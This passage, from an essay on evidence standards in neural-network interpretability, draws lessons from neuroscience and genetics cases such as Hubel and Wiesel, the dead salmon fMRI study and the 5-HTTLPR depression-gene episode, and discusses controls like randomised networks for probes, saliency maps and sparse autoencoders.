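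A statistical test would have added little to a contrast like that. Suppose that, after finding a cell's preferred angle, they moved a vertical slit across its field ten times and a horizontal slit ten times, and the cell fired at every vertical crossing and no horizontal one. If the angle made no difference, all ten responses would fall on the vertical crossings by chance once in 184,756 tries. This would be unlikely to happen even once among several hundred cells.

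Hubel and Wiesel worried that an optical artifact, rather than chance, was producing their result. Anyone who squints at a street lamp can see vertical rays coming from it, and Hubel recalls that it took them months to convince themselves that nothing similar was happening in their experiments. He was most convinced by finding several cells with different preferred angles on a single path of the electrode through the cortex. A flaw in the cat's eye or the projector could hardly have favoured vertical lines for one cell and oblique lines for its neighbour.

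Hubel and Wiesel also compared two ways of delivering the light, through an instrument that shone it into the eye and on a screen in front of the cat, and got similar results whenever they tried both on the same cell. They sliced the brains afterwards and confirmed that every cell they described lay in the grey matter of the striate cortex. They used differences in firing patterns to exclude fibres that merely carried signals in from elsewhere. Hubel had already seen cells fail to respond to diffuse light in cats that were awake and moving about, which suggested that anaesthesia wasn't the cause.

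Hubel and Wiesel also limited their claims to what 45 cells could support. They warned that the sample was small and that their electrodes might have missed small or quiet cells. They counted 36 cells that responded to one eye only and nine that responded to both, and declined to draw any conclusion about the true proportions. Their next large study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), described 303 cells from 40 cats. They called 233 of these simple, meaning that a map of where light excited or inhibited the cell was enough to predict its responses. For lack of time, they had studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli. They listed these separately and said that some might have turned out to be complex cells with further study.

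Hubel and Wiesel chose their cells unsystematically, which is a serious flaw in a claim about how common something is, but not in a claim that it exists. The volcano researcher can follow their example if she reports that one unit responds to volcanoes across several kinds of text. To report that most of the model's units respond to only one topic, she would need a random sample.

Hubel's lecture also includes an example of what happened without such checks. In an earlier study, a spot of light produced electrical responses all over the visual cortex, whichever part of the retina it fell on. Some took this to refute the idea that the cortex contains a map of the retina. Hubel thinks the spot was almost certainly so bright, in an eye adapted to the dark, that light scattered across the whole retina. The physiologists Talbot and Marshall had already mapped the cortex carefully in 1941, and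 in retrospect he was surprised that doubts about the map had survived their work.

### Concepts that came with a test

Hubel and Wiesel's data have lasted better than some of their concepts. They found cells that responded less when a line grew too long, and named them "hypercomplex" because they seemed to come after simple and complex cells in a series. Another researcher later found the same property in cells that otherwise behaved like simple cells, and by 1981 Hubel thought the name awkward. Researchers could relabel the cells without repeating the recordings, because the response to a long line did not depend on the theory that the cells formed a series.

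The cortical column is a harder case. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch, and found that nearly all the cells directly below a given point on the surface responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He proposed that the cortex is organised in vertical columns. According to *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), the idea met so much scepticism that Mountcastle's own co-workers asked not to be named as authors.

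Haueis argues that Mountcastle had no theory of the cortex to test at this stage and was working out a concept for something nobody had described. But the concept came with a criterion for whether columns existed. An electrode going straight down should keep recording from cells with the same preferences, while one going in at 45 degrees should record from cells whose preferences gradually shifted. Mountcastle found both. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) also uses the column as an example of how researchers can form new concepts through exploration when existing ones fall short.

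Researchers who talk about features usually have no such criterion, which makes their loose use of the word riskier than Mountcastle's use of "column". But even a good criterion did not settle whether columns matter. In 2005 the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of work and described "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Sceptics think columns are a by-product of how the cortex develops. A volcano latent could likewise pass every test of whether it responds to volcanoes and still have no function in the model.

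### One stain, two conclusions

Half a century before Mountcastle, neuroscientists had a longer argument about whether nerve cells are separate from one another, a more basic question. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found that if he hardened brain tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaked it in silver nitrate, a few cells turned black to their finest branches while the rest stayed clear. Before this, anatomists had seen mostly a tangle. Golgi concluded that the fine branches of nerve fibres merge into one continuous network, and that the brain works through this network as a whole.

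The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal took up Golgi's stain in 1887 and concluded, contrary to Golgi, that nerve cells are separate. He improved the stain by applying it twice. He also worked on birds and on embryos and very young animals, whose fibres have not yet grown the fatty sheath that keeps the stain out. In this tissue he could follow fibres to their ends, and he saw them stop close to other cells without joining them. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's view.

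More slides prepared in the same way could not have settled whether nerve cells were separate or joined, because the gap between two cells is typically around 20 nanometres wide, roughly a tenth of what a light microscope can resolve. An anatomist who saw two fibres touch could not tell whether they had joined. Most anatomists accepted Cajal's view that the cells were separate in the 1890s, partly because other kinds of evidence supported it. Wilhelm His had seen nerve fibres grow out of single cells in embryos, and August Forel had noticed that when he damaged nerve cells, the degeneration did not spread through a network. Electron microscopists saw the gap in the 1950s. By the end of that decade, physiologists had also found some nerve cells that pass current to each other directly, through what were later found to be tiny channels, though each cell keeps its own membrane.

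Golgi's mistake did not stop anyone from using his stain, and Cajal needed the stain to correct him. This supports publishing a new method before its inventor can interpret the results properly. But Golgi was a careful observer, and he could still hold the wrong view for more than thirty years because his evidence was compatible with both answers. If two groups train SAEs on the same model and disagree about whether a concept is one feature or several, they too may need a different kind of evidence more than additional SAEs.

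### The salmon and the imaging studies that followed

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of activity, in many thousands of small blocks of brain called voxels. The changes are slight, so researchers use statistics to decide which voxels responded. They see results only after many processing steps, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could hear their cell fire over a loudspeaker.

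In 2009 Craig Bennett and three colleagues carried out the dead salmon study from which Méloux and colleagues took their title. They showed the fish photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared scans of its brain taken during the photographs with scans taken at rest, and counted a voxel as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, when about eight would be expected to pass by chance. Several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. False positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for testing so many voxels at once, none remained, even at a much looser threshold.

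An interpretability researcher who searches for a feature also risks mistaking chance for a finding. If she screens 100,000 latents for an association with volcano passages and accepts any that would arise by chance one time in a thousand, she should expect about a hundred false positives. Hubel and Wiesel also searched through many cells, but the effects they reported were far too strong and regular to be the best of several hundred chance results.

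The salmon study showed what happens when researchers skip a correction. In *Cluster Failure*, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016) tested whether the corrections worked. They took scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner and analysed them as though the people had been doing a task, so any group effect they found was false. They ran about three million such group analyses with the three most common software packages. The methods were set to produce at least one false finding in 5 per cent of analyses, but some common ways of finding clusters of active voxels did so in up to 70 per cent.

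The packages relied on an assumption about how quickly the similarity between neighbouring voxels falls off with distance, and real scans did not fit it. One package also contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years. A permutation test, in which the researcher shuffles the data many times to see how large a cluster arises by chance, mostly gave false-positive rates close to 5 per cent. Eklund and colleagues first wrote that the results called some 40,000 studies into question, but later corrected this to "a number of" studies, since many had used other methods.

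Even researchers who have sound software must make many small choices when analysing data. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, for instance that activity in a certain region falls as the possible loss grows. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams that reported a significant result was 84 per cent for one hypothesis, about 6 per cent for three others, and between 21 and 37 per cent for the remaining five.

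The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest. Many had similar maps of the brain at an intermediate stage of analysis, and reached different conclusions mainly because they drew the line between active and inactive in different places. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' maps, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Researchers can therefore agree fairly well on the data and still publish contradictory conclusions if each team reports only whether a threshold was crossed.

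Imaging researchers had numbers, thresholds and error rates, so they were not too loose in Olah and Jermyn's sense. But for years they trusted a procedure without running it on data where the right answer was "nothing". This supports Olah and Jermyn's suspicion of unvalidated measures. It also shows the value of controls, because a salmon scan and a set of resting scans were enough to expose the problem. Méloux and colleagues regard the salmon as the easy case, since a standard correction removes the false finding. They worry more about incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

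### Recording from a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't easily check their methods against the truth, because nobody knows how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) chose a system that people do understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I computer and an Atari games console. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

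They then removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might destroy small areas of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the games, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and whether a game fails without one depends on which operations the game needs. It would therefore be a mistake to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong fails without it.

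Other methods also produced plausible results that explained little. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a cell in the visual cortex might be tuned to a stimulus, though the chip has no transistors for brightness. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few patterns, some matched real signals, including the clock signal that synchronizes the chip. But the analysis did not recover the parts an engineer would describe, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic on them.

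The microprocessor test has limits, because a brain is built differently and a method that fails on a chip might do better on a brain. The three games it used were also a poor set of behaviours, because each uses almost everything the chip can do. Hubel and Wiesel made progress by choosing very simple stimuli. Similarly, a researcher who could write her own programs for the chip could run one that only adds and another that only copies a number, then find the transistors that matter only for addition. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs just as freely.

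### When controls are cheap

Hubel and Wiesel had good reasons for studying only 45 cells in depth. Each cell took hours, and they had to anaesthetise each cat, keep it on artificial respiration, and kill it at the end, so they couldn't go back to a cell the following week to try another stimulus. Locating a cell also took great effort. Haueis describes how Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell struggled to find the tracks their electrodes had left in the brain, until they used a photograph of the blood vessels on its surface to see where an electrode had gone in.

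An interpretability researcher has none of these difficulties. She knows exactly which layer and position her unit occupies. She can copy the network, zero a unit and restore it a second later, and run the same hundred thousand passages as often as she likes. Méloux and colleagues point out that she can also make comparison networks easily. She can randomise all the weights, or only those in one block of layers, or use a copy saved partway through training. Each comparison tests something different. For example, if a probe finds volcanoes equally well in the copy saved partway through training, whatever the probe detects did not depend on later training.

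Some controls were easy to run in neuroscience too. Bennett's needed only one fish, and Eklund's used scans that other researchers had already collected and shared. Imaging researchers could have run both kinds of check years earlier. Controls are even easier to run in interpretability, so a researcher who leaves out the random network can't say that it was too much work, though she can still say that she had more promising uses for her time.

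Defenders of tolerance can reasonably reply that access to a system does not supply the right concepts for understanding it. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip at every moment and rerun it at will, but they still could not identify its registers and adders from the recordings. Hubel and Wiesel once recorded three cells at the same time on their electrode, all with the same preferred angle, while Mountcastle was visiting. Mountcastle had discovered columns a few years earlier, yet none of the three men saw that the cells were evidence of columns in the visual cortex too.

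Hubel and Wiesel could also draw on existing knowledge of a kind that interpretability researchers may lack. Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, notes that much was already known about how people and animals see when their work appeared. When their cell responded to the edge of the slide, they already had the concepts of a line and its angle. A researcher who finds a unit that is active on divorce proceedings, line breaks and the word "volcano" may lack the concept needed to understand it, like Bushnaq's researcher, who had never heard of entropy.

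But the reply does not excuse her from running controls, because a control can show that a concept is false even if it doesn't reveal the true one. If Jonas and Kording had believed in Donkey Kong transistors, they could have removed the same transistors while running twenty other programs. If some of those programs failed too, they would have had to give up the label, although they still would not have known that the transistors were adding numbers. The volcano researcher, who has tested her unit only on text about tax law, can run the same kind of control in an afternoon by zeroing the unit while the model reads about weddings and football. If the model's predictions get worse there too, she should stop calling it a volcano unit, even if she has no better name for it.

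## When a striking pattern is evidence enough

Olah and Jermyn think a pattern can be so striking that controls are unnecessary. They call this the **signal of structure**, which they define as any structure in a researcher's qualitative observations that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". It must therefore reflect some structure in the thing she is studying, even if she doesn't understand it.

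They describe this kind of evidence as an informal relative of statistical significance. In a significance test, a scientist tests a hypothesis she has already chosen against chance. Here she notices a detailed pattern she did not predict, and rejects chance as the explanation because it could not produce anything close to that pattern.

### Why cherry-picking does little harm

Besides Hooke's cells, Olah and Jermyn give two examples from networks that classify images. One is the weights between curve detectors in a network called InceptionV1. A curve detector is a unit that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and the weights between these units form an orderly pattern. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue about what the pattern means, but that it is too complex to be noise.

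The other example is DeepDream, a Google program that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen whatever a network already responds to in it. In a picture of clouds, for example, eyes and dogs' faces appear. Even someone who doesn't know what these images show about the network can see that they aren't random.

Such patterns survive cherry-picking, as Olah and Jermyn argue of Hooke's cells, because even a long search would not turn up so much detail by chance. Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose eight curve detectors in one layer connect to eight in the next, and all 64 weights follow one rule: positive if the two detectors have similar angles, negative if not. Random signs would all obey the rule once in $2^{64}$ tries. Now suppose the researcher searched a million groups of units and, in each group, tried every possible order of the units to find the tidiest. She should expect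 this many matches by chance:

$$10^6 \times (8!)^2 \times 2^{-64} \approx 0.00009$$

Even though her search was enormous, the pattern can't be luck. But with four detectors in each layer and 16 weights, the same search would produce nearly 9,000 matches by chance. Cherry-picking is harmless only when the pattern is far too detailed for the search to have found it by chance. Olah and Jermyn expect many such patterns in interpretability because the field is young. In older fields, people have already found the obvious ones.

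### What great detail leaves open

The volcano researcher's twenty top passages easily pass this test. If one passage in a thousand is about volcanoes, twenty passages drawn at random would all be about volcanoes once in $10^{60}$ tries, so it hardly matters how many units she looked at. She has ruled out noise but still has to rule out three other explanations.

A researcher who finds a striking pattern still has to work out where it came from. Her method may have produced it, as the alcohol produced Huxley's jelly. It may have come from the text, because passages about volcanoes share words whatever the network does with them. Or it may be in the network but mean something other than what she thinks. Olah and Jermyn exclude the first two possibilities by definition, since a true signal of structure can only come from structure. But she can't tell whether a pattern meets that definition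 from how striking it is.

Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this problem, using the example of saliency maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. Some saliency methods produce striking, highly structured pictures, but most of the structure comes from the original image. Olah and Jermyn conclude that a researcher needs some other argument or experiment to trust these maps, not that the maps are worthless. Whenever several things interact, such as a network and an input, they want her to consider every possible source of the structure and look for less interesting explanations before she relies on it.

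### Saliency maps on random networks

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this and several other kinds of map by destroying what a network had learned and drawing the maps again. One test replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of those labels.

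Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, which makes its maps more attractive. Those maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without a trained network.

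They explain how this can happen with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area $a$ is the same at every position, so the gradient is the same too. It differs only near places where $a$ changes, which tend to be edges. A network with this design will therefore outline the objects in an image even if its weights are random.

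Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging maps by eye. With methods that multiply each pixel by a gradient, they could still make out the shape of a bird after randomising several blocks of the network. But the maps had changed a great deal. When they counted the sign of each value, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In Anthropic's tanh study, by contrast, the team found what the statistics had missed by reading latents.

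A saliency map can also correctly stay the same when the network is randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if an image contains one handwritten digit on a blank background, good maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. So they designed tasks for which the correct maps would differ. In one, they pasted two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. They accept that nobody should explain a network with a method that ignores it, but they doubt that the randomisation test is strong enough to choose between methods.

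This is a good defence of Guided Backpropagation, but the original pictures still aren't evidence of what the network learned, because someone who sees only the outlined digit can't tell whether the network was trained. The espresso map is better evidence, because the pasted image contains both objects and nothing in it favours the espresso.

### Which part of the score comes from the text

Heap and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, asked the same question about SAEs. They compared five versions of each Pythia model:

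- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights they had all replaced with random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the trained ones
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that "volcano" never entered the model as the same numbers twice.

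They scored 100 latents from each SAE using fuzzing, in which a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether the right tokens are marked in a set of passages. At the largest model size, 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained model and the random ones overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings scored close to chance.

Random weights did well on ordinary text, but trained weights did no better than guessing in the noisy version, where the tokens had no stable identity. A good score therefore seems to depend mainly on the same words always entering the model as the same numbers, which is all a latent needs to respond to the word "volcano".

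The overlap is not universal. Heap and colleagues found a clear gap for small models. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers that model chess games and found considerably more meaningful structure when the transformer itself had been trained. Heap and colleagues think language may be special because a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare.

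They also suggest why a random network might preserve structure. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a list of activations is $x = Dz$ plus some noise, where $D$ holds the features' directions and $z$ their strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

which has the same features in new directions, so an SAE has much the same chance of finding them. Random layers may even add apparent structure. In one toy experiment, the outputs of a random two-layer network looked fairly sparse to an SAE even when the inputs were unstructured noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

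### A dead salmon made of film reviews

Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they found the directions along which the sentences differed most and checked whether a sentence's position along any of them correlated with its sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success, although the network had learned nothing.

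They deliberately left out the correction for running many tests, and they expect that a standard one would remove these correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as bad luck, so they repeated the experiment with 1,000 sentences and compared trained BERT with 100 random copies. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

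so 20 random networks are just enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. At every layer the probe on trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer could they distinguish it statistically from probes on the random copies.

Probes for parts of speech did better. On BERT's middle layers, they beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

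Their last test used place names. A probe on a small Pythia model predicted each place's latitude and longitude, and it explained about 45 per cent of the variation using the embeddings alone, before the model's layers had done anything. When they randomised the layers and kept the embeddings, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. Most of the geographic information was still already in the embeddings, so someone who plotted the probe's predictions might see a real, rough map of the world and wrongly attribute it to the layers.

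### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues separate four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

- Estimation error. The result depends on the particular seed, dataset or settings, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for it. She might find her volcano latent with one seed and lose it with the next.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the kind she allows fits badly. She may look for a single volcano direction when the model spreads the subject over several dimensions.
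- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measure and the claim. She shows that a probe can read "volcano" from the activations, and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error. A randomised-network control exposes much of the mismatch between measure and claim, because a score that an untrained network also gets can't support a claim about what the trained network learned. The film-review example has both problems. If the researcher reruns her whole search on random networks, she will also learn how many of her discoveries the search would produce by chance.

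But the control doesn't catch every mismatch. A probe may do far better on the trained network than on any random one and still detect information that the trained network never uses. The control also helps little with misspecification, which she finds by measuring how much error remains in her best explanation.

#### Two volcano units

Méloux and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a tiny network that has two redundant parts. The same problem could arise in a model where units A and B both switch on when a passage is about volcanoes, and either one is enough to make the model predict "lava". One researcher zeroes B, sees that the model still predicts "lava", and reports A as the circuit. Another zeroes A and reports B. A third reports both. All three explanations reproduce the model's predictions perfectly.

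More volcano passages won't distinguish the three explanations. A preference for simple explanations won't either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Comparing them with a random network won't help, because it has no tendency to predict "lava" and all three explanations would beat it.

The researchers can settle the question by switching A on while the model reads about a bakery. The model now predicts "lava". If B were the whole circuit, the prediction would not have changed. Switching B on rules out A as the whole circuit in the same way, so only the explanation with both units fits every result. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits until someone finds those interventions.

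Méloux and colleagues consider several objections. Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to discover it. Méloux and colleagues don't reject this, but they point out that these researchers have the most need for evidence that singles out one explanation. Others expect better methods to solve these problems without a statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the better methods so far, such as probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. A pragmatist might judge explanations only by whether they help with a concrete task. Méloux and colleagues sympathize with this view, but a benchmark without a control can still reward a spurious explanation.

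These arguments bear on the signal of structure because a pattern can be very detailed without showing which interpretation is correct. A's and B's top passages could both form extremely striking patterns even if neither A nor B is the circuit.

### How far the random networks count against inspection

A defender of qualitative work can reply that the findings on random networks are true. A random transformer does keep the word "volcano" distinct from other words, so an SAE that finds a latent for it has found something real. Adebayo and colleagues similarly point out that an image network's architecture gives it useful representations before training. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation a random network performs.

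This reply is correct, but it narrows what the researcher has discovered. If a random network has the same latent, she has learned something about text and transformers in general. To learn what training added, she needs to compare the two networks. For the place names the difference was real but small, and for film reviews it was too small to detect.

A better reply is that Olah and Jermyn recommended looking, not trusting an average score. Someone who read the latents in Heap and colleagues' experiment would have had a good chance of noticing how closely those from random networks were tied to particular tokens. The average score missed this difference from trained networks, but Heap and colleagues found it by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

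Inspection can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model, then briefly read the best-scoring latents from a random sample of 200. Many looked abstract, such as one for words that express kindness and another for expressions about future events and deadlines. In one version, the researchers used fixed random directions to determine when each latent is active, and about 30 per cent of the latents still scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. That SAE had 73,728 latents, so if the sample was typical, a researcher could choose her examples from more than 20,000 that scored this well.

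This doesn't show that the abstract latents were illusions. The model was trained, so its activations may well contain information about kindness, and a random direction may pick some of it up. But the researcher who finds the kindness latent can't conclude that her SAE has discovered one of the model's own units, even if she finds a hundred more like it. Cherry-picking does matter here, because the question is no longer whether the pattern is noise.

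### When to trust the signal

A researcher can trust a striking pattern when it contains detail that only the network could have supplied. The weights between curve detectors pass this test because the researcher reads them directly, without an input image, and random weights would show no such order. DeepDream also passes. The starting photograph and the program that alters it both affect the result, but neither could have supplied the dog's face that appears in a photograph of clouds. In both cases, the researcher can rule out other sources by argument. The outline of a bird in a saliency map fails the test because the bird is already in the photograph.

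When a researcher can't rule out a source of a pattern by argument, she has to remove that source and check whether the pattern remains. Suppose her latent is active on passages about volcanoes in English, Finnish and Japanese. The three words for "volcano" have nothing in common, so the pattern can't come from a single token's embedding. But trained embeddings may already place the three words close together. To claim that the model's layers connect the languages, she should randomise the layers, keep the trained embeddings, and see whether she still finds such a latent.

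There may also be sources she hasn't thought of and so can't remove. She is safer if a second method with different weaknesses gives the same pattern, for instance if switching the latent on makes the model write about lava in all three languages.

Finally, the signal supports only the claim that some structure exists. Olah and Jermyn say that there is clearly something there with the curve detectors, but they leave its interpretation open. The volcano researcher can say the same about her latent once she has seen a striking enough pattern and ruled out its other sources. To claim that the model uses the latent to predict "lava", or that it is the only latent the model uses for this, she needs the interventions that separate A from B.

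Researchers may follow up a striking pattern before doing any of this. But Olah and Jermyn offer the signal of structure as a way to tell whether a qualitative result is real. Someone who uses it this way is making a claim rather than exploring, so she should be able to say what else could have produced the pattern and how she knows it didn't.

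## How uncaught errors compound

A researcher who believes something false about her volcano unit loses a few days if she finds out the following week, but other people may lose much more if she publishes it first. An error **compounds** when it does more damage as later work takes it for granted, which can happen through a chain of studies or through a shared tool.

In a chain of research, each result assumes the one before. Suppose a colleague reads that a unit detects volcanoes and traces the circuit that activates it. A student uses this circuit to explain why the model confuses Etna with Vesuvius, and an engineer edits the model based on that explanation. If the unit actually responds to encyclopaedia prose, all three have built on a mistake.

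A flaw in a shared tool affects every study that uses it, even if none of the studies cites another. If forty groups use an ablation script that zeroes the wrong layer, they will all publish wrong ablation results for the same reason.

### Chains, shared tools and separate results

Suppose each of five results in a chain is 90 per cent likely to be right if the results it builds on are right. The probability that all five are right is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. For ten results it is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so a ten-step argument probably contains an error even though each step is likely to be right given the steps before it.

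Five separate results also have a 59 per cent chance of all being right, but an error in one of them does less damage. If the second is false, the other four still stand, whereas in a chain only the first does. On average, 4.5 of the five separate results are right, compared with $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^5 \approx 3.7$ in the chain. With ten results, the averages are 9 and 5.9.

Now suppose the five results share a tool that has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and that nothing else can go wrong. The five results are then either all right, with a probability of 90 per cent, or all wrong.

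| How the five results are related | All five right | None right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 59% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.5 |
| Chain | 59% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Shared tool | 90% | 10% | 4.5 |

The shared tool is the hardest case for a reader to judge, even though it looks best in the table. Readers count five agreeing papers as five pieces of evidence, although the papers would agree just as well if the tool were broken.

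The figures for the chain are a worst case because they rest on the assumption that any result built on a false one is also false. A later result can have independent support, as the concept of the cell did when biologists gave up Schwann's account of how cells form.

### What an error costs until someone catches it

We can estimate the work that false results waste by multiplying four quantities:

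$$W = F \times r \times T \times c$$

The wasted work is $FrTc$, where $F$ is the number of false results, $r$ is the number of projects that researchers build on each one per year, $T$ is the number of years until someone catches the error, and $c$ is the number of researcher-months a project takes. With 10 false results, two projects a year on each, and three researcher-months per project, errors that last half a year waste $10 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 30$ researcher-months, and errors that last two years waste 120. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for interpretability.

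The formula counts only projects built directly on a false result, and some of those projects will attract followers of their own. If a share $q$ of them attract as many as the original did, the waste grows exponentially:

$$W = \frac{Fc}{q}\left(e^{qrT} - 1\right)$$

If one project in four does this, the waste is about 34 months when errors last half a year and 206 months when they last two years, so errors that last four times as long waste about six times as much time.

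Both formulas overstate the loss somewhat, because a student who spends three months on a false circuit still learns how to trace circuits and may leave code that others can use.

### The depression gene

One well-documented case comes from genetics. Twin studies suggest that depression is moderately heritable. In the 1990s, researchers could not cheaply read the whole genome, so they guessed which genes might matter. A favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that carries serotonin into brain cells. This was a sensible guess, because scientists had already linked serotonin to mood. Part of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version.

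The first study of 5-HTTLPR and depression appeared in 1996, and attempts to replicate the early findings gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues proposed a reason, reporting that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version of 5-HTTLPR. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by the middle of 2018.

An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that this one gene inspired at least 450 papers. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits. By then, researchers had tested almost 200 genes, with few robust findings.

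In a 2019 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described how studies of the gene built on one another. Researchers asked whether 5-HTTLPR also affected how well antidepressants worked, and a few studies suggested that it did. A meta-analysis of 15 studies then found an effect with a p-value of 0.0001. A later cost-effectiveness analysis supported testing patients for the gene before treating them.

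Alexander was writing about a study by Richard Border, a graduate student at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues. They tested the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten depression studies, using several large samples with about 620,000 people in total. They published their analysis plan in advance. They tried several definitions of depression and looked for genes that affected it only in people who had been through trauma or poverty.

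As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. 5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect, with or without stress. The two exceptions were weak. One variant had a tiny effect on symptom severity, and one gene was associated with depression in one large sample but not in the other.

Border's team also checked that their data could reveal a real effect. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two thirds. In simulations, they would almost certainly have detected genetic effects of the size that small studies can find, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random. University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) reports that they concluded the earlier findings were false positives and that scientists should abandon this kind of hypothesis. Matthew Keller, the senior author, added that depression is still heritable,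 through very many variants, each with a minuscule effect.

If each of the 450 papers took three researcher-months, together they took more than 110 researcher-years. That is only a rough indication of the wasted work, because some of the papers must have helped to expose the error.

The antidepressant studies could be right even if the depression finding is wrong, because a gene could affect how patients respond to a drug without affecting their risk of the illness. Border's team tested whether the genes affect the risk of depression, so Alexander went further than the new study when he concluded that the whole chain was false. But researchers had looked at 5-HTTLPR in antidepressant patients because they believed it mattered to depression, and would have had less reason to look otherwise.

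The studies were also too small. The median sample in 103 studies of genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009 was 345 participants, whereas it would take about 34,000 to reliably detect the strongest single variant from a later search of the whole genome. A small study can report a significant result for a weak effect only if chance exaggerates the effect. In those 103 studies, 96 per cent of the new findings were significant, compared with 27 per cent of the attempts to replicate earlier ones. The meta-analysis of 15 studies was therefore less reassuring than its p-value would normally be, because averaging published studies does not remove a bias that most of them share.

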